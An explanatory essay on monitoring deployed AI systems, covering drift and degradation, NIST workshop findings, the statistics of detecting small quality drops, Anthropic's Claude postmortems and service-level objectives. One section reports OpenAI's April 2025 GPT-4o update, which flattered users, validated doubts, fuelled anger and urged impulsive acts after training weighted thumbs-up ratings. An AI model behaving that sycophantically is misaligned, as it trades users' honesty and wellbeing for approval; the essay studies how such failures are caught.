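# Monitoring deployed AI systems: alerting, service levels and the detection of declining quality and safety

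## What monitoring has to add once a system is in service

Monitoring an AI system means collecting and analysing data from it while people use it, to find out whether it still does what its operator wants. Operators of ordinary software have long watched latency (the time a request takes), error rates and availability. When those look healthy, operators mostly trust the program, because it runs the same code as yesterday. These measures reveal less about an AI system. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its accuracy, fairness, relevance or safety gets worse.

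Developers test these systems before release, usually with offline evaluations, which use a fixed set of tasks outside live service. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) call such tests valuable but explain why they fall short. A controlled setting cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and a model may respond differently to the same input at different times, so one good answer in testing does not guarantee another. Online evaluation, which scores outputs on live traffic, fills part of this gap. The operator still has to decide what counts as good enough, whom to alert when scores fall, and what that person should do.

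### An assistant that gives a million answers a day

Suppose a retailer's support assistant gives 1,000,000 answers a day. A language model writes the answers, and software called a harness supplies its standing instructions (the system prompt), tools for looking up orders, memory handling and default settings. On a normal day, 4% of the answers, or 40,000, are bad, meaning wrong, useless or against the retailer's own rules. Nobody at the company sees most of these, because staff check a random 500 answers a day, one in every 2,000, and find about 20 bad ones.

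An outage is easy to notice because the assistant stops answering or returns error codes, which any standard tool detects within minutes. Degradation is a fall in the quality or safety of the answers while the service stays available. It is harder to notice because a wrong answer, such as an incorrect refund date, doesn't produce an error code. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the outputs, or the relation between them, and it may or may not be harmful.

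Drift and degradation can each occur without the other, though people often treat them as the same thing. In December half the customers ask about delivery dates. The inputs have drifted a long way, but if the assistant is good at delivery questions, the failure rate may go down. In January the retailer cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, and nobody updates the help page the assistant relies on. The questions and answers look the same as before, but the relation between the question and the right answer has changed, which engineers call concept drift. Every customer who asks about the refund period now gets a wrong reply. If one question in a hundred concerns that period, this fault raises the failure rate from 4% to about 5%, adding nearly 10,000 bad answers every day. A statistical comparison of each month's text with that of an ordinary month, such as October, would flag the change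 in December but miss the fault in January.

Naveed and colleagues make the general point that an operator can observe a shift in outputs without checking any answers, but the shift does not establish that performance has fallen. Concept drift was also the property monitored least often in their sources, appearing in two of 94. One likely reason is that detecting it requires ground truth, a record of the right answers. Rao and colleagues list the lack of good ground truth among the barriers to monitoring, since correct labels in live service often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive. The retailer's ground truth is its 500 daily checks, which are a small sample. At a 5% failure rate, staff would find 25 bad answers a day on average instead of 20, but chance alone produces a count that high on roughly one ordinary day in seven. The sample is even smaller for a slice of the traffic (a subset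 such as one language). If 2% of customers write in Polish, the day's sample holds about ten Polish answers.

Operators can also degrade a system themselves by cutting costs. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, a preprint from Microsoft Security Research, lists truncating inputs, falling back to weaker models and aggressive caching as measures that lower accuracy without triggering an alert. Vinay adds that users notice the loss long before monitoring systems do. The preprint gives no measurement for that claim, but it is easy to believe of a company that monitors only latency and errors.

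### Reference implementations

Many AI services begin as a reference implementation, code that shows how a system should work. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to tools and data, has a public collection of seven reference servers, small programs that each give a model an ability such as reading files or fetching web pages. The maintainers offer them as educational examples and "not as production-ready solutions", and tell developers to work out their own security safeguards. But *MCP Servers*, an entry in a third-party directory, describes the project's official servers as "production-ready integrations", including GitHub and Slack servers that the maintainers have archived.

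OpenAI took a similar position with gpt-oss, a pair of models whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developers' notes describe most of the code as educational and "not expected to be run in production". According to the copy of those notes in the *gpt-oss* entry on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, the simplest version of the code needs at least four H100s, which are expensive data-centre processors, because it is not optimised.

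One of these warnings concerns security, and the other concerns education and efficiency. Neither mentions monitoring, which is understandable because a demonstration has no customers. But a developer who puts demonstration code in front of customers usually starts without telemetry, the metrics, logs and traces that a running system records about itself. For the support assistant, useful telemetry would include each question and answer, the versions of the model and the system prompt, and the help pages that the assistant consulted. Without these records, nobody can later reconstruct what the assistant told people.

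Demonstration code has no objective either. The operator has to choose a service-level indicator, which is a measure of how well the service works, and a service-level objective, which is the internal target for that indicator over a period. The retailer might choose the share of acceptable answers and aim for 95% over four weeks. (If it promised that figure to a client, with a remedy for missing it, the promise would be a service-level agreement.) Somebody must then write the alerts, the rules for when a reading justifies interrupting someone's work. The alerts have to go to an owner who understands them and has the authority to undo a change or switch the assistant off. A repository can supply sample code for the indicator, the objective and the alerts, but the operator has to provide the owner.

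"Reference implementation" can also mean the developer's own version of a model, against which people compare other deployments. Hosts can configure the same model differently. OpenAI does not offer gpt-oss through its own programming interface, so users run the models on other software or send requests to outside hosts. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, gives sample code for reaching the smaller gpt-oss model through a provider called Fireworks AI. A developer's reference version may well run in production, with all the telemetry that the teaching code lacks.

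### Six kinds of monitoring and no agreed method

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation studied how far monitoring practice had progressed. In April and May 2025 it held three online workshops, one with 33 experts from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 people from the NIST AI Consortium. (These figures add up to 216, but the published report also gives a total of over 250.) Staff also read 87 papers dated no later than June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments into themes, and Rao and colleagues derived six categories of monitoring from the workshops and papers. The right-hand column below applies these categories to the support assistant.

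| Category | Question for the operator | Example for the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | The share of refund answers that match current policy |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Response times and failed requests |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs of high quality? | Whether customers come back with the same question |
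| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? | Attempts to extract another customer's address |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws, standards and rules? | Whether stored conversations meet privacy law |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether one group of customers bears most of the errors |

The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. A wrong refund date is both a failure of function and a low-quality output, so two teams could each reasonably expect the other to catch it. Safety has no row of its own, so harmful answers could fall under human factors, security, compliance or large-scale impacts, depending on who is hurt and how. Workshop participants discussed human factors proportionally more than the papers did, and the papers gave more space to security.

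The main finding is a lack of trusted methods. Participants said they lacked standards to check their monitoring against, and some did not know whether anybody had assessed the commercial tools. Others were unsure what to measure, partly because good measures depend on how a system is used. A metric for refund answers is no use to a hospital, for example, and one participant complained that this variety kept their organisation from building a common monitoring platform. Participants also asked how to set a baseline, the normal level for comparison, and how far a system may depart from it before someone has to act.

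A second gap concerns what happens after monitoring detects a problem. One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Others asked who was responsible for fixing an incident and whether anyone who found a problem would have the power to act on it. These questions are awkward for the retailer because the model may come from one company, the harness from another and the help pages from a department that knows nothing about either.

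The report by Rao and colleagues is based on opinions, which limits its strength as evidence. Staff took notes but made no recordings, the speakers are anonymous, and the report can list a concern as a gap even if only one person raised it, without counting how many organisations share it. The material dates from the first half of 2025, so some gaps may have narrowed since. Rao and colleagues also suggest that suitable methods may already exist in research outside AI, and that people in the field may overlook them because they go by other names.

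### Five layers and six stages

Naveed and colleagues approached the subject through published sources, in a manuscript submitted to a software-engineering journal. They searched academic databases, preprints and the first 200 results of a web search, and kept 94 sources: 37 academic publications and 57 pieces of "gray" literature, a category that includes 39 websites of monitoring tools. They divide a system into five layers where things can go wrong:

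- preprocessing, which takes in and prepares the data;
- inference, the path from prepared input to model output;
- the agentic layer, where a model plans, remembers and uses tools over several steps;
- serving infrastructure, meaning the computing, network and storage underneath;
- the application and the business around it, where outputs reach people.

January's refund fault shows why the division matters. The stale page enters during preprocessing, the wrong answer comes out at inference, and the damage appears in the application layer as disputes and repeat contacts. An operator who monitors only inference might score answers for faithfulness, meaning agreement with the page the assistant consulted. The refund answers would all pass because they agree with the outdated page.

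Most of the sources concentrate on inference. None covers all five layers, and only eight cover four. This gap is slightly less serious for systems that aren't built around agents, because they have no agentic layer and so only four layers to monitor. But for an agent that looks up orders and issues refunds, the missing layer could be the one that handles the refunds.

The review also sorts monitoring techniques into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyze and respond. The refund fault can pass through all of them.

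1. Define. The retailer chooses the share of bad answers as its measure, takes 4% as the baseline and sets a threshold. An alert at 25 bad answers in 500 would often be a false alarm, one raised when nothing has got worse. A threshold of 35 would be quieter, at the price of a longer detection delay, the time between the start of a decline and the alarm.
2. Observe. The system logs questions, answers and the pages behind them. Nobody has judged anything yet.
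3. Detect. Staff, or an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's outputs), mark the sample. The total may look ordinary. But about five of the 500 answers concern the refund period, and all five are wrong in the same way, which is far more telling than a rise from 20 to 25. A judge that has only the old help page to go by will miss them.
4. Notify. An alert reaches the owner, or a figure changes on a dashboard and waits for someone to look.
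5. Analyze. An engineer reads the traces and finds the old page.
6. Respond. The retailer replaces the page, or blocks refund answers until it can. Naveed and colleagues count something as a response only if it changes the system or sets a change in motion, so an alert alone does not qualify.

In the sources, the middle steps of this sequence, detection and alerting, are mostly automated, while people still choose the metrics and work out what went wrong. The most frequently reported challenges also concern the work left to people. Tracing a fault to the component that caused it comes first, reported by 31 sources. Gaps in organisation and skill, including unclear responsibilities and ownership split between teams, come next with 30, and only ten sources offer anything that addresses them. Participants in NIST's workshop had described a similar problem, in which an anomaly is detected but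 there is no plan for responding to it.

There is less evidence on how well any of this works. Of the 94 sources, 78 present a monitoring approach or a tool. Forty-five of those report no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, such as running the monitor on a stored dataset, and nine evaluated monitoring in live production. Since 42 of the 45 come from the gray literature, mainly tool vendors' websites, the lack of evaluations partly reflects what vendors choose to publish, and a tool without a published evaluation may still work well. But the reviewers excluded approaches with no evidence of real-world deployment or use by practitioners, which should have made live evaluations more common among the sources.

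Even the sources with evaluations mostly report technical results, such as a detector's accuracy or the delay it adds, and seldom measure whether engineers handled faults better or customers were better off. For generative AI, most of the published evidence is vendors' claims. A retailer choosing a tool will find many that offer alerts, but very little published evidence of how many days each would take to detect 10,000 extra bad answers a day.

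## Why offline evaluations missed real declines in quality

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have published postmortems (reports explaining a fault after it is fixed) on declines in their own products. The postmortems include dates, which show how long each decline lasted. Together they describe three episodes between April 2025 and April 2026, in which seven changes made answers worse. Both companies had tested before release, but in all three episodes users were complaining before the company had worked out what was wrong.

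### Claude in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the infrastructure that serves Claude. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and also offers it through the outside platforms Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, aiming for the same quality everywhere.

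The longest-running fault, a routing error, began on 5 August, when some requests for the Claude model Sonnet 4 started going to the wrong servers. Anthropic had configured those servers for an upcoming context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens, which are words or parts of words. At first the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. The share began to rise on 29 August, after engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the way the service divides requests among its servers. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The share never exceeded 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

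These shares understate how many people the fault affected. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to return to the same wrong server. As a result, some users got many poor answers in a row while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other.

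A second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to its TPU servers. The models occasionally produced tokens that made no sense in context, such as a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer or an obvious syntax error in code. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The remaining fault was a compiler bug that an earlier workaround had hidden. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and then draws one from the more probable candidates. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at a setting where the model should always choose it. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround. On 25 or 26 August 2025 (the postmortem gives both dates), they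 corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround. This exposed the bug, which was in approximate top-k, a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable tokens. With certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together), the shortcut returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5, suspected it in Opus 3 and could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4, though it reversed the August change there too.

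Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not tell these complaints from the normal variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. It released the routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and completed it on the outside platforms later that month. On 9 September, Anthropic told users about the routing fault and one other in a status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025). Corrupted text was quicker to find, because Thai script in an English answer is plainly a malfunction, whereas a slightly worse answer could just be bad luck. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes an earlier notice that a change to the serving software had degraded Opus 4.1 for some requests from 25 to 28 August, 56.5 hours in all, before Anthropic reversed it. The postmortem gives the same dates for the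 corrupted output in that model.

Before releasing a change, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also try the system by hand and release changes to a small group first. The company says its evaluations did not capture the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A benchmark that marks only the final answer would give full credit to a solution with a garbled line in the middle, even though a user would see that line. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made examples of the problem hard to find. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

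Anthropic admitted that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". It had already added a test for unexpected characters, and it promised evaluations that could better distinguish a working installation from a broken one. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and to build tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

### How an average hides a small fault

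A fault that ruins 0.8% of answers can lower average accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points, and only if the model would otherwise have got all of those answers right. If the model is normally 80% accurate and the fault strikes at random, a fifth of the ruined answers would have been wrong anyway, so accuracy falls by 0.64 points. The unaffected answers dilute the damage in the average, even if the damage to each affected answer is total.

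An evaluation score also varies by chance, because it depends on which questions happen to be in the test and on the randomness in the model's answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to tell a real difference from this variation. Suppose an operator runs one batch of tasks on a healthy version of the system and another batch on a suspect version. Statisticians call each batch an arm. The operator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of finding a real fall (80% power). With separate tasks in each arm, Miller's formula becomes:

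n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

n is the number of tasks per arm, p₁ and p₂ are the two versions' accuracies, and d is the difference between them. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance and power. Because the formula divides by the square of d, detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many tasks. The table applies the formula to a model that is normally 80% accurate, using shares from the routing fault and assuming the largest possible fall.

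| Share of answers ruined | Where the share comes from | Largest fall in accuracy | Tasks needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | Peak on Amazon Bedrock | 0.18 points | about 778,000 |
| 0.8% | Early August | 0.8 points | about 39,800 |
| 16% | Worst hour, 31 August | 16 points | about 120 |

The fault was probably harder to find than this. Anthropic has not said what fraction of the misrouted answers were bad. If only one in ten was, the early fault lowered accuracy by 0.08 points at most, and finding it would take about 3.9 million tasks per arm. Common benchmarks are far smaller. Miller lists 5,000 questions for MATH, a mathematics test, and 164 for HumanEval, a coding test. Even a gap of two points on a few thousand items is often within the noise, according to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results.

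Better statistical methods help only up to a point. If both versions answer the same questions, the operator can compare them question by question, which removes the variation due to some questions being harder than others but not the randomness in the model's answers. If each source accounts for half the variance, this paired comparison reduces the number of tasks needed from about 39,800 to about 20,000. Asking every question ten times would then reduce the number of questions to about 2,000, but each version would still have to give about 20,000 answers.

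Many evaluations also look more precise than they are. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors, the usual measure of this uncertainty, are 40 to 60% too small in typical pipelines. A reported standard error of one point would then be between 1.7 and 2.5 points. Miller shows that one cause is treating related questions as independent. In DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for that relation tripled the standard error. Miller worked at Anthropic and published this nine months before the misrouting began, so the company already had the statistical knowledge.

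Dilution also affects an operator's own checks. For the retailer's support assistant, a fault in 0.8% of answers would affect 8,000 answers a day, but a daily sample of 500 would contain only about four. Heavy users are better placed to notice. If the fault occurs at random, someone who sends 50 requests has about a one-in-three chance of encountering it.

Testing each slice separately avoids the problem without a huge sample. If every answer from the misconfigured servers had been bad, accuracy on those servers would have fallen from 80% to zero, and a few dozen tasks would have been enough to show it. Even a milder fault would have been clearer there than in the average. But somebody first has to suspect that the type of server matters, and in August 2025 nobody had yet made that connection.

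### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The following spring users complained again, this time mainly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the decline to three changes in the harness and its settings. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API. For this episode, Anthropic published the affected products, models and dates, but not the share of traffic affected.

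On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before answering, from high to medium. At the high setting, some users had waited so long that the screen seemed frozen. Anthropic's evaluations had shown "slightly lower intelligence" at medium effort but much shorter waits for most tasks, and the company judged the tradeoff worthwhile. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default. The company restored the high default on 7 April and has called the original decision the wrong tradeoff.

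A change on 26 March introduced the caching bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that on later turns the model can use the reasons for its previous edits. To reduce the cost of resuming a session that had been idle for more than an hour, engineers meant to clear the old reasoning once. The code instead cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent block. The model had less and less record of why it had done things, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tools. The repeated clearing also caused requests to miss the cache, a temporary store that makes successive requests cheaper. Anthropic believes this is why some people reached their usage limits faster than expected.

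This bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One changed message queuing, but only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's thinking and incidentally suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the builds that customers used. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on 10 April.

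Stale sessions, which Anthropic described as a corner case, were routine for at least one heavy user. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open on his machine and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. One person's habits cannot establish how common this was, but a tester who opens a fresh session for every task would never encounter the bug.

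The last change added two sentences to the system prompt. Opus 4.7, a new model, tended to write at length, so on 16 April Anthropic instructed it to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in final answers unless a task required more. Several weeks of internal testing and a set of evaluations had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation that followed, the company ran a broader set of evaluations and performed ablations, removing one line of the prompt at a time to see its effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

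The company began investigating complaints in early March, but as in the previous summer, it could not at first distinguish them from normal feedback, and neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems. It published its full explanation on 23 April, 50 days after the first change. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's executives had earlier attributed the decline to changes made to reduce waiting times and in response to feedback about token use. Users had meanwhile gathered evidence, including an audit of session logs whose findings broadly fit the three causes.

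Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build of Claude Code. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt, and to continue ablations. Any change that might trade intelligence for something else would get a longer trial period, wider evaluations and a gradual release.

Anthropic's 2025 promises may have had some effect, since in 2026 the company could immediately confirm that its API and inference layer, the part that had failed the previous summer, were sound. It did not explain how it knew, so the link to those promises is a guess. Either way, checks on the inference layer could not have revealed a bug in how Claude Code assembled its requests.

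### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or the users' own interests. On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and it completed the release the next day. The new version flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, so the update was a safety problem as well as an irritating change of tone. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update had gone to GPT-4o users generally, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so dilution cannot explain why the tests missed the sycophancy.

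The first of OpenAI's two published accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. OpenAI promised to change its training and system prompts, let more users test models before release, and run more evaluations. The account did not discuss the results of tests run before the launch.

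OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained a sycophantic model update. OpenAI refines its models by having them write responses, scoring these with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

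The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. So did the A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, reported that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the evaluations in the release process measured sycophancy specifically, although OpenAI was researching related subjects such as emotional reliance. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good scores and decided to launch because the users who had tried the model liked it.

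OpenAI had written that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, later gave a somewhat different account. It reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts may be compatible if the discussion never became a formal test result. But if the employees are right, the testers had identified the problem more precisely than OpenAI's description suggests.

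The A/B test failed because it measured whether users liked the answers, and training had already given extra weight to answers that users liked. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the test were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. A larger test would have measured the same preference more precisely and made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

Willison (2025) argues that OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its expert testers. That criticism of this launch is fair but hard to turn into a general rule. OpenAI has not published how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. If they often do, always deferring to them would block many good releases.

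OpenAI promised that behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could in future block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, try an opt-in trial phase and announce even subtle updates.

Restoring the previous version did not entirely solve the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that these included the March version OpenAI had just restored. An operator who compares each release only with the one before it can miss a decline that builds up over several releases.

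### What the tests lacked

The seven changes got past the tests for several reasons, often more than one per change. The times in the table run from release until the company first fixed the change or began to reverse it, except where the company treated models separately.

| Change | Time in service | Main reason the tests did not stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted Sonnet 4 requests | 30 days | Few requests affected, noisy scores, and no continuous quality tests on the live service |
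| Corrupted output | 8 days | No release test for unexpected characters |
| Faulty token selection | 9 to 18 days, depending on the model | Appeared only with certain batch sizes and configurations |
| Lower reasoning effort | 34 days | Tests showed a small loss, which Anthropic accepted |
| Reasoning cleared on every turn | 15 days | Appeared only in resumed sessions, and other experiments masked it |
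| Word limits in the system prompt | 4 days | Evaluations covered too narrow a range of tasks |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 4 days | No release test for sycophancy, and the A/B test measured what users liked |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* sorts the Claude Code failures in much the same way, into different builds, a particular session state and evaluations that were too narrow. It also concludes that Anthropic's evaluations caught none of the three problems, which doesn't quite match Anthropic's account. The tests did show a loss at medium effort, but they could not show how much it would matter to someone who used the tool all day, and Anthropic misjudged that.

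Adding more questions to an evaluation reliably reduces only one of these problems, noise. However many tasks an evaluation included, it would have missed the misrouting if it sent them all to correctly configured servers, and the caching bug if it ran them all in fresh sessions. Extra coding problems would not have measured flattery.

When staff use a different build from customers, the remedy is to test the public build through the same route that customers' requests take. For the same reason, Anthropic's promise to evaluate production systems continuously was more relevant to the misrouting than a larger benchmark would have been. Testing the public build would not have been enough to catch the caching bug, because the display experiment suppressed the fault there too. Testers would also have had to reproduce customers' settings and leave a session idle for an hour.

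A test that measures the wrong thing is harder to correct because its results look reassuring. The retailer could make the same mistake by judging its support assistant on customers' ratings. A customer told that a refund is on its way may give five stars, then learn two weeks later that the company had already rejected the claim. To catch such errors, the retailer would also have to check the assistant's answers against order records.

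### The case for offline evaluation

Seven failures in two companies' products are weak evidence of how often offline evaluation works. Companies write postmortems about faults that reached the public, but they have less reason to describe a bad prompt or a flattering model that a test stopped, so most of the problems that offline evaluation catches go unpublished.

Anthropic did find a drop from the new prompt instruction once it ran broader evaluations. A fall in live scores could have had several causes, because the instruction came out on the same day as a new model and together with other changes to the prompt. An offline ablation can hold the model and the tasks constant and remove a single line. It also needs a manageable sample. In one of Miller's worked examples, a paired test needs 969 questions to find a difference of three points, whereas finding the early misrouting would take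 tens of thousands of tasks.

The finding calls for some caution because Anthropic published neither the number of tasks nor a margin of error, and it reported a drop on one evaluation out of an unspecified number. If a company runs 20 evaluations at 5% significance on an unchanged system, it should expect about one false alarm. The drop appeared in both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though still a possible one if both attempted the same questions. Removing two sentences from a prompt had almost no downside, so Anthropic had good reason to act before it was certain.

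Offline tests can also check for a known danger before it reaches users. As Hill and Valentino-DeVries pointed out, Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, three years before OpenAI released its update without one. The caching bug might also have been avoidable. When Anthropic later had Opus 4.7 review the faulty code along with the code it depended on, the model found the bug, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. But the engineers already knew which changes to examine, and Anthropic did not say how many false warnings such a review would raise across the rest of its code.

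The advantage of fixed tests is clearest for rare and serious situations. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 live messages would contain about one such message, whereas a fixed test can consist entirely of them. OpenAI reported improvements in mental-health conversations both on recent live traffic and on a set of deliberately difficult cases graded by experts.

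## Service-level objectives and what providers promise

Whether an evaluation runs before release or on live traffic, somebody has to decide what score is good enough. Naveed and colleagues put that decision at the start of monitoring. Engineers have long set targets for availability by choosing an indicator, setting an objective for it, and working out how much failure the objective allows. Sometimes they also promise customers a figure in a contract. The same steps can apply to the quality of an AI system's answers, but the companies that sell access to language models have mostly applied them only to availability and speed.

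### From an indicator to a contract

For availability, the indicator is usually the share of requests that the service answers without an error. An objective of 99.9% over 30 days leaves an error budget of 0.1%, so the service can be completely down for about 43 of the 43,200 minutes in that period and still meet the objective.

| Objective | Outage allowed in 30 days | Failures allowed per million requests | Chance that 20 calls all succeed |
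|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7 hours 12 minutes | 10,000 | 81.8% |
| 99.5% | 3 hours 36 minutes | 5,000 | 90.5% |
| 99.9% | 43 minutes | 1,000 | 98.0% |
| 99.99% | 4 minutes | 100 | 99.8% |

The last column matters for agents, which may call a model many times to finish one task. If a task needs 20 calls and each has a 99.9% chance of succeeding, the whole task succeeds 0.999²⁰ = 98.0% of the time, so about one task in 50 fails even though the provider has met its objective.

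That multiplication assumes that calls fail independently, but real failures tend to cluster. If the service failed only during one 43-minute outage and each task took a minute, nearly every task would fall entirely inside or outside the outage, and about 99.9% would succeed. The real figure probably lies between 98.0% and 99.9%, and an operator can find it only by measuring whole tasks. Retrying a failed call helps with scattered errors but does little during an outage.

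Whether the objective counts minutes or requests also affects how much of the budget an outage uses. Suppose the retailer's support assistant handles 100,000 questions in its busiest hour and 10,000 in its quietest. If the objective counts minutes, a 43-minute outage uses up the whole budget whenever it happens. If it counts requests, the budget for 30 million answers is 30,000 failures. The outage would cause about 72,000 failures at the busiest time, more than twice the budget, but only about 7,200 at the quietest.

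An error budget also helps an operator decide when to take risks. A team may be willing to release a risky change if it has used ten of its 43 minutes by the middle of the month, but may prefer to wait if it has used 40. Alerts often depend on the burn rate, which is how quickly a fault is using up the budget.

A provider that breaches a service-level agreement usually owes the customer a credit against their bill. A cautious provider promises less than it aims for. If it aims for 99.95% availability but promises 99.9%, it misses its internal objective after about 22 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, and has about another 21 minutes before it owes credits.

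### How to measure the speed of a language model

A language model sends its answer a token at a time, so one figure cannot fully describe its speed. Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. Time between tokens is the gap between each piece and the next. Together they determine the total time for an answer of n tokens:

total time = time to first token + (n − 1) × average time between tokens

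If the first token arrives after half a second and each later token takes 20 milliseconds (a rate of 50 tokens per second), a 300-token answer takes about 6.5 seconds.

Whether the time to the first token or the total response time matters more depends on the task. *AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) cites work by Thangarajah and colleagues on coding assistants. Someone waiting for a suggested line of code needs the first token quickly, while someone who has asked the assistant to reorganise a file usually waits for the complete result, so the total time matters more.

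Throughput is the number of requests or tokens a server handles per second across all its users. Providers can often raise throughput by processing more requests together, but each user may then wait longer. A more useful measure counts only the requests that meet a latency limit. If a server completes ten requests per second but only seven start within one second, its throughput within that limit is seven requests per second.

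Averages can make a service look faster than many users find it. Suppose 95 of 100 requests take one second and five take 21 seconds. The average is two seconds, although no request took two seconds. Percentiles show the spread more clearly. The median, or p50, is one second, because at least half the requests finish in that time. The p99, the time within which 99% of requests finish, is 21 seconds. Slow requests affect a larger share of agent tasks, because one task can make many calls. If each call independently has a 5% chance of being slow, a task with 20 calls has a 64% chance of including at least one slow call.

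### What the providers' terms cover

OpenAI sells two services with a 99.9% uptime agreement. Under *Scale Tier for API Customers*, customers buy at least 30 days of capacity in advance on one specific version of a model. Under *Fast mode for API Customers*, they pay a higher price per token than usual. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the price is twice the standard rate, according to the developer guide *Fast mode*. However, a footnote in the Portuguese version of OpenAI's Fast mode page restricts the uptime and latency agreements to Enterprise customers.

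Anthropic's *Service tiers* describes the availability of the company's standard tier as "best-effort". Its Priority Tier has a target of 99.5% uptime, but Anthropic no longer sells that tier, and only organisations with an existing commitment can use it.

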